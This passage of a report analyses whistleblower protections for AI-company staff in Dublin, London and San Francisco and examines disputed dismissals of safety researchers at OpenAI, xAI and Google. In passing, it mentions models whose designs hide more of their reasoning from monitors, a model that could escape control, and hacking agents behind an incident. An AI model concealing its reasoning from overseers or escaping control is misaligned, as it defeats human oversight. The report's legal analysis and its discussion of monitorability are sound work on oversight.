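It is harder to determine whom she can tell outside the company. The easiest external route is to a *prescribed person*, a regulator or other body that ministers have listed for particular subjects. She must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's subjects and that her information is substantially true. In 2025 the list included the data protection regulator and members of Parliament, but no body responsible for AI models as such. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was not on it. MPs can receive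 disclosures only on subjects assigned to someone else on the list, so they do not cover AI models as such either.

Stricter conditions apply when a worker tells anyone else, including a journalist or the EU's AI Office. She must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. One of the following must also be true: she has already told her employer or a prescribed person, she reasonably fears retaliation if she tells them, or no prescribed person covers the subject and she reasonably fears that her employer would hide the evidence. The law relaxes these conditions for an exceptionally serious failure. A London researcher who used the AI Office's reporting tool would therefore have a weaker claim to protection than a colleague in Dublin who sent the same message.

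Ministers could close this gap without a new Act of Parliament by adding the AI Security Institute to the list. But the institute relies heavily on companies' cooperation to test their models, and they might share less with a body that also collected complaints about them. A regulator with its own legal powers would be a better recipient for complaints, but the UK would first have to create one for AI.

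British law also gives workers less help before a dispute begins. It does not require most private employers to have a reporting channel, acknowledge reports or give feedback. If a worker suffers a detriment short of dismissal, the employer has to show why it acted. If it dismisses her, she wins only if the disclosure was the sole or main reason, and in the first two years of a job she generally has to prove that herself. Compensation has no upper limit. Within seven days of the dismissal, she can also ask a tribunal for interim relief, which would keep her pay going until the case ends.

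Recent UK reform has been modest. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made sexual harassment an explicit category of wrongdoing from April 2026. Members of both Houses of Parliament have proposed an independent Office of the Whistleblower, but none of their bills had become law by the end of 2025. The government consulted on wider changes to the whistleblowing rules in 2026.

### The same concern in three cities

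Suppose the researcher is an OpenAI employee who reports the missing test after 2 August 2026 and gets the poor review three months later.

| | Dublin | London | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she can rely on | Breach of the AI Act, or danger to health or safety under Irish law | Breach of a legal obligation, including a foreign one, or likely danger to any individual | Breach of SB 53, or a catastrophic danger if she is a covered employee |
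| Outside body for an AI concern | AI Office or an Irish regulator | None listed specifically for AI | California Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Proof about the review | OpenAI must justify it | OpenAI must show its reason | She must first link it to her report, unless a presumption applies |
| Going to the press | Protected in narrow conditions | Protected in narrow conditions | Not protected by SB 53 |
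| Local terms in OpenAI's policy | EU and Irish entries | None | None, but the main policy names the Attorney General's hotline |

Workers in Dublin are in the strongest position on most of these points. OpenAI's Irish entry adds gross mismanagement, negligence and actions that endanger health or safety to the types of concern covered, and lists the Protected Disclosures Commissioner among the outside recipients. The EU entry also makes the compliance team responsible for impartial follow-up and lets the person reporting ask to meet the team. OpenAI limits that entry to member states "with 50 or more employees", the same size at which the Directive requires a company to have an internal channel. The Directive's ban on retaliation has no such threshold, so a worker in a smaller EU office would still be legally protected from retaliation even if the appendix did not apply to her.

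OpenAI says it leaves a country out of the appendix if local law adds no terms or does not apply to the company. That is a doubtful reason for omitting the UK, whose law sets its own conditions for going to regulators and the press. The omission does not reduce the London researcher's rights, but she would have to learn about them elsewhere.

An employee in San Francisco has advantages in remedies, including a possible court order restoring her job and a high standard of proof for the company. She can also have more at stake. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, note that a foreign employee may lose her visa along with her job, and that US whistleblower statutes do not explicitly cover equity, which makes up roughly half of engineers' pay at Anthropic according to self-reported data. They recommend the EU's deadlines for acknowledgement and feedback as a model for US agencies,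 but not its protection for public disclosure, because that would be unprecedented in the United States.

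## Dismissals that staff call retaliation and companies call discipline

AI companies have dismissed several people who had raised concerns about safety, security or ethics. In the public cases, the company has usually said the person mishandled information. When someone who raised a concern has also broken a rule, both sides can be partly right, and the dispute is about why the company acted.

### The three researchers at OpenAI

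Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the outside review of the Hugging Face hack. Balesni tested models for misalignment and also worked on that investigation. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Their main concern was *monitorability*, the ability to catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. They feared that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning unseen. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, Balesni posted a proposal against such designs in a Slack channel of about two dozen staff, including the chief scientist. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had drafted the proposal. By August,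 Balesni and others had written their own version, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak said he had also complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

These were ordinary work discussions, which is where OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns. None of the three has described filing a report with the compliance team or the hotline, so there may be no record of when each concern was raised and who handled it. Without one, a court would have to reconstruct the concerns from Slack messages and people's memories.

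The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks, OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. California restricts such requests but allows them when an employer reasonably believes the messages are relevant to a misconduct investigation. The team saw that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

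In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, in interviews and in posts on X, the researchers have described the reasons the company gave them. The last column lists evidence that might settle each dispute.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | Records that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing | Slack messages, and any instructions about using Signal |
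| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and removed sensitive details first | The permission, and the version he sent |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Her requests to IT, her message to the executive, and the mailbox logs |

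Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason for his dismissal verbally, with "no details on what I said or did or when", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the company dismissed him for raising concerns about monitorability. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

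OpenAI has described the misconduct only in general terms. On 1 October it said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). KJZZ reported that OpenAI told NPR they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself.

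In a note on 9 October, which Financial Express reproduced, OpenAI's research leaders cited "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They wrote that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. If Wang's account is complete, she made such a mistake. OpenAI must therefore believe either that she did more than she has described or that she did not act in good faith.

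OpenAI said that it generally keeps individual employment matters private. That is a good reason not to publish the details, but it does not explain why the company would withhold details of Korbak's own conduct from him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that an earlier case may have made OpenAI cautious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in 2024, said the company had told him explicitly why, and his account made OpenAI look worse. A written reason also commits the company to one version of events, which the employee can test against the evidence.

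### The letter and the response

The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and published it on 8 October. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve monitorability, and clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Korbak and colleagues also mentioned a rumour inside the company about a shared board-level memo, and wrote that nobody had ever raised this with them. If the memo played any part in the decision, OpenAI dismissed them without hearing their answer to one of the allegations.

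OpenAI's research leaders agreed with the recommendations, but the committee has not published its own response. That matters because the letter was partly a complaint about the management that answered it.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the three people it had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. OpenAI had until 13 November to answer, but such a letter has no legal force. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, when their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas.

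By early December, none of the three had announced a lawsuit, and no court, regulator or board committee had published a finding on the dismissals.

### Devin Kim and xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and led its research tooling for post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training. On 3 October 2025 he announced that September had been his last month there. On 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, he sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in a California state court. He had recently become president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

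Kim alleges in his complaint that he repeatedly objected to the lack of safeguards on the Grok chatbot, and that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected them despite Elon Musk's instructions to test properly. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, he also alleges that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and tried to avoid EU safety rules by misrepresenting a coding model's metrics. In mid-September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to give colleagues a safety presentation, Ba allegedly told him they should go their "separate ways".

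The complaint describes concerns that Kim raised with his manager and a dismissal without a substantive reason. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment when he filed it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. No court had tested these claims when the press reported the suit in June.

The dates when Kim scheduled the presentation and when Ba first proposed dismissing him could matter a great deal. A calendar invitation should show the first, and personnel records should show the second. If Ba had already asked human resources in August to arrange the dismissal, the presentation is unlikely to have caused it, though Kim's earlier complaints still could have.

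xAI might also cite Kim's farewell post, which LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* quoted. He wrote cheerfully about building some of the world's best systems to speed up Grok's development and did not mention a dispute. This is weak evidence against him, because people looking for their next job rarely attack the last one in public.

Kim alleges that the lack of safeguards "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts. His emphasis on unlawfulness fits California's general whistleblower law, which requires a suspected violation, but xAI could reply that he predicted violations rather than reported them. The EU allegation seems more concrete, but the California law covers breaches of federal, state and local rules, so a breach of EU rules would probably not be enough by itself.

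### Earlier disputes, and one from January 2026

| Person and employer | Concern and channel | Company's stated ground | Known record of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, December 2020 | Risks of large language models, in a research paper; treatment of minority staff, in an email to colleagues | She had resigned | Google's email accepting her resignation |
| Blake Lemoine, Google, July 2022 | A chatbot was sentient; raised with managers, then publicly | He broke confidentiality and data security policies | A termination email, by his account |
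| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, April 2024 | Weak security, in a memo to colleagues and then to board members | Leaking information | An earlier warning from human resources, by his account |
| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, January 2026 | Plans to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT, raised with colleagues | Sex discrimination against a male colleague | Not public |

Google had told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a leaving date. Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she says it dismissed her. Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru, for moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her own emails for evidence of how Google had treated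 Gebru. Collecting evidence this way can give an employer a separate reason to dismiss someone, whatever their motive.

Lemoine's case is unusual because his concern was for the AI system itself. Google said it had reviewed the chatbot 11 times and found his claim "wholly unfounded". The breach was easy to establish because he had published his conversations with the chatbot. It is unclear whether Google would have dismissed an engineer who published a similar transcript for a different reason.

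Aschenbrenner's case most resembles that of the three researchers. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* cites an April 2024 report by The Information that OpenAI had dismissed him and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation into leaks, and adds that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* covers Aschenbrenner's later statement that the leak was a document he had sent to outside researchers for feedback, and his argument that OpenAI had already made public the planning timeline it mentioned.

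He also said that a company lawyer had asked him about his views on AI progress, his loyalty to the company, and what he had been doing when the board removed Sam Altman. According to his account, as summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI told him explicitly that it would not have dismissed him without the security memo. OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns did not lead to his departure. Notes taken at the exit meeting could show which account is accurate, but neither side has published any.

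Beiermeister, formerly OpenAI's vice president for product policy, told The Wall Street Journal in February 2026 that the discrimination allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. OpenAI has a stronger privacy argument here than in the other cases, because the allegation involves a colleague who may also need protection. The key evidence would show whether the colleague complained before or after she objected to the product, and whether anyone encouraged him to.

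### How a court separates pretext from cause

A *pretext* is a false reason that an employer gives to hide the real one. Balesni has called the dismissals "pretextual", but he would not have to prove this to win a whistleblower claim in California. The state's Supreme Court ruled this in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). In that case, a paint company's salesman used the company's ethics hotline to report that his supervisor had told him to spoil slow-selling paint so that a retailer would have to discount it. The company later dismissed him for missing his targets.

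The court ruled that he did not have to show that the missed targets were a false reason, only that his report contributed to the decision. SB 53 sets the same standard. That rule would suit the OpenAI dispute, because a researcher could have both used an unapproved app and exhausted executives' patience with his warnings. Showing that the stated reason was false matters more in a separate wrongful discharge claim, like the one in Kim's suit, where the unlawful motive must have been a substantial reason for the dismissal.

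Firing an at-will employee for a reason that turns out to be wrong is not necessarily retaliation. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni says part of him wishes it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If a court accepted that explanation, he would probably lose a retaliation claim.

A dismissal soon after a complaint suggests a link, especially if the employee's earlier reviews were good. But timing is weaker evidence for safety researchers than for most workers, because raising concerns is part of their job. Anyone OpenAI dismissed from a safety team would probably have criticised something within the previous month. The three dismissed employees had been raising concerns for months, while the leak inquiry came only weeks before their dismissal. Timing alone therefore fits OpenAI's account at least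 as well as theirs.

The most useful test in the OpenAI case may be how the company treated comparable staff, because the security team also interviewed other people. A court could ask how many of them used Signal with outsiders, how many had turned on disappearing messages, and who kept their jobs. If, for example, 10 people had done both and OpenAI dismissed only the three best-known critics, it would need a good explanation for keeping the other seven, such as evidence that they had never discussed sensitive work. If it had dismissed all 10, including people who had never criticised the company, the retaliation claim would look weak. For Wang, the fairest comparison would be with other staff who still had access to an executive's mailbox after they stopped needing it.

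To show that the dismissals were discipline, OpenAI would need documents from the time of the decision: its investigation file, the policy as it stood when the researchers sent the messages, and a dated record of who approved each dismissal and why. The researchers have less evidence because they lost access to the company's systems when they left. A lawsuit would let them demand relevant documents, though OpenAI could withhold some as legally privileged. The Signal messages may be gone, which would make it harder for either side to prove whether the researchers shared anything secret.

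A court would also notice if the company's reasons changed. OpenAI's public statements are broadly consistent, because all of them concern sensitive information, but they may conflict with what it said in the meetings. Korbak says that OpenAI mentioned only his communication with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR when it alleged a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI may have had further grounds that it chose not to give Korbak. If so, it will have to show that it relied on them at the time.

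Greenblatt's position makes it harder to say which channels were "sanctioned". He worked for Redwood, but METR had hired him to help analyse the Hugging Face records, and he has since joined METR. A message to him about those records could have been part of Korbak's job, while one about a future model design could have been an unauthorised disclosure. A rule that names organisations but not subjects would not distinguish between these messages.

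### Which cases fall under SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for the law's protection.

| Case | In force at the time? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Yes | Showing that they reported a specific catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's transparency rules |
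| Beiermeister | Yes | Erotic content is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it |
| Kim | No | Dismissed more than three months too early |
| Aschenbrenner, Lemoine and Gebru | No | Dismissed years too early |

The three researchers are close to the kind of employee the legislature had in mind, assuming they worked in California. OpenAI is a covered company, and their work included assessing dangerous behaviour in models. Their discussions with a board member, executives and managers could count as reports to people with authority over them.

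It is harder to tell whether SB 53 protects what they said. An argument that the industry should avoid certain designs sounds like a policy proposal, while a warning that a particular model could escape control because its reasoning had become harder to monitor comes closer to a specific danger. Korbak had worked on what made Astra-class models harder to monitor, so he may have written such a warning. Messages to METR or Greenblatt would not qualify, because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak solely for how he spoke to METR, as he says it told him, the law might not help him. He would have to connect the dismissal to what he had said inside the company.

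For a dismissal on 1 October, California's separate 90-day presumption of retaliation would cover the period from 3 July, which includes Balesni's August proposal. But the presumption would apply only if the proposal disclosed a violation of law, and recommending a safer design does not do that by itself.

Kim might not have qualified for SB 53's protection even if the law had come into force earlier, because he led research tooling and a court might not have found him responsible for managing catastrophic risk. Aschenbrenner's memo would fit the law better, since SB 53's list of critical safety incidents includes some thefts of model weights.

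### Whether the dismissals silenced colleagues

The researchers argue that their dismissals have a *chilling effect*, meaning that colleagues now keep quiet to avoid the same treatment. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Wang worries that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is really happening. Both are well placed to hear such fears, but they are parties to the dispute, and no current employee has publicly confirmed the claim.

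Mowshowitz noted that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, but they may also have been following instructions or have known facts they could not share. Former staff have been more open. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, warned that staff at any AI company could lose their jobs at any moment. People who have left are no longer at risk of dismissal, so their willingness to speak reveals little about current staff.

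OpenAI says that its staff argue about safety every day, and there is some evidence for this. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and the company did not dismiss them en masse. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and glad that he was allowed to say so. But a company can frighten its staff without dismissing hundreds of critics, and the three it dismissed were among the most prominent. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI had excellent grounds, because colleagues who do not know the grounds cannot tell which conduct to avoid.

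One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI might use their dismissals to end its work with METR, had not come true by late October. OpenAI instead announced that it had run a pilot that embedded METR and Redwood researchers to assess its safety systems, although METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. This kind of access works only if staff are frank, because embedded auditors still need someone to tell them which logs matter.

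The House Democrats, citing The New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face hack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

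Anthropic has adopted a rule that could reduce the uncertainty about what staff may share. Its staff should share information with METR's embedded researchers except in listed categories, such as model architectures. Under a similar rule at OpenAI, Korbak could have discussed the hacking agents' records freely, and Balesni would have known to get explicit permission before discussing new designs. There would still be disputes about borderline subjects, but far fewer.

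OpenAI could also measure the effect by comparing the number of safety reports, and the share that were anonymous, before and after 1 October. Fewer reports and a higher anonymous share would suggest fear, though publicity about the hack could also change both figures. An anonymous survey by an outside organisation would be better, especially if it had asked the same questions before the dismissals.

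### Why public cases are a biased sample

Almost everyone named here had advantages that most employees lack, such as a public reputation, good prospects elsewhere, or journalists who wanted to talk to them. An engineer who depends on her employer for a visa, or who accepts a confidential settlement, is much less likely to become a public case. So is someone who only lost a project or received a poor review, like the researcher who reported the skipped cyberattack test. People whose misconduct is easy to prove also have good reason to keep quiet.

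These influences push in different directions, so nobody can calculate how common retaliation is from the cases that reach the press. Suppose companies dismiss 100 people who had raised concerns, and 20 of those dismissals are retaliation.

| Who goes public | Retaliation cases made public | Other cases made public | Retaliation as a share of public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the 20, and 5% of the 80 | 10 | 4 | 71% |
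| 10% of each group | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| 5% of the 20, because companies settle the strongest claims, and 15% of the 80 | 1 | 12 | 8% |

The true rate of retaliation is 20% in every row, but a reader who saw only the public cases could conclude that it was the norm or that it was rare.

Press coverage adds another bias. Journalists pay more attention to OpenAI than to smaller developers, and its staff are in close contact with safety researchers who publicise such disputes. So the four OpenAI and Google episodes since 2020 that involved safety or ethics staff do not show that those companies retaliate more than DeepSeek or Mistral. Staff at DeepSeek and Mistral may have fewer complaints, or they may have fewer people to tell about them.
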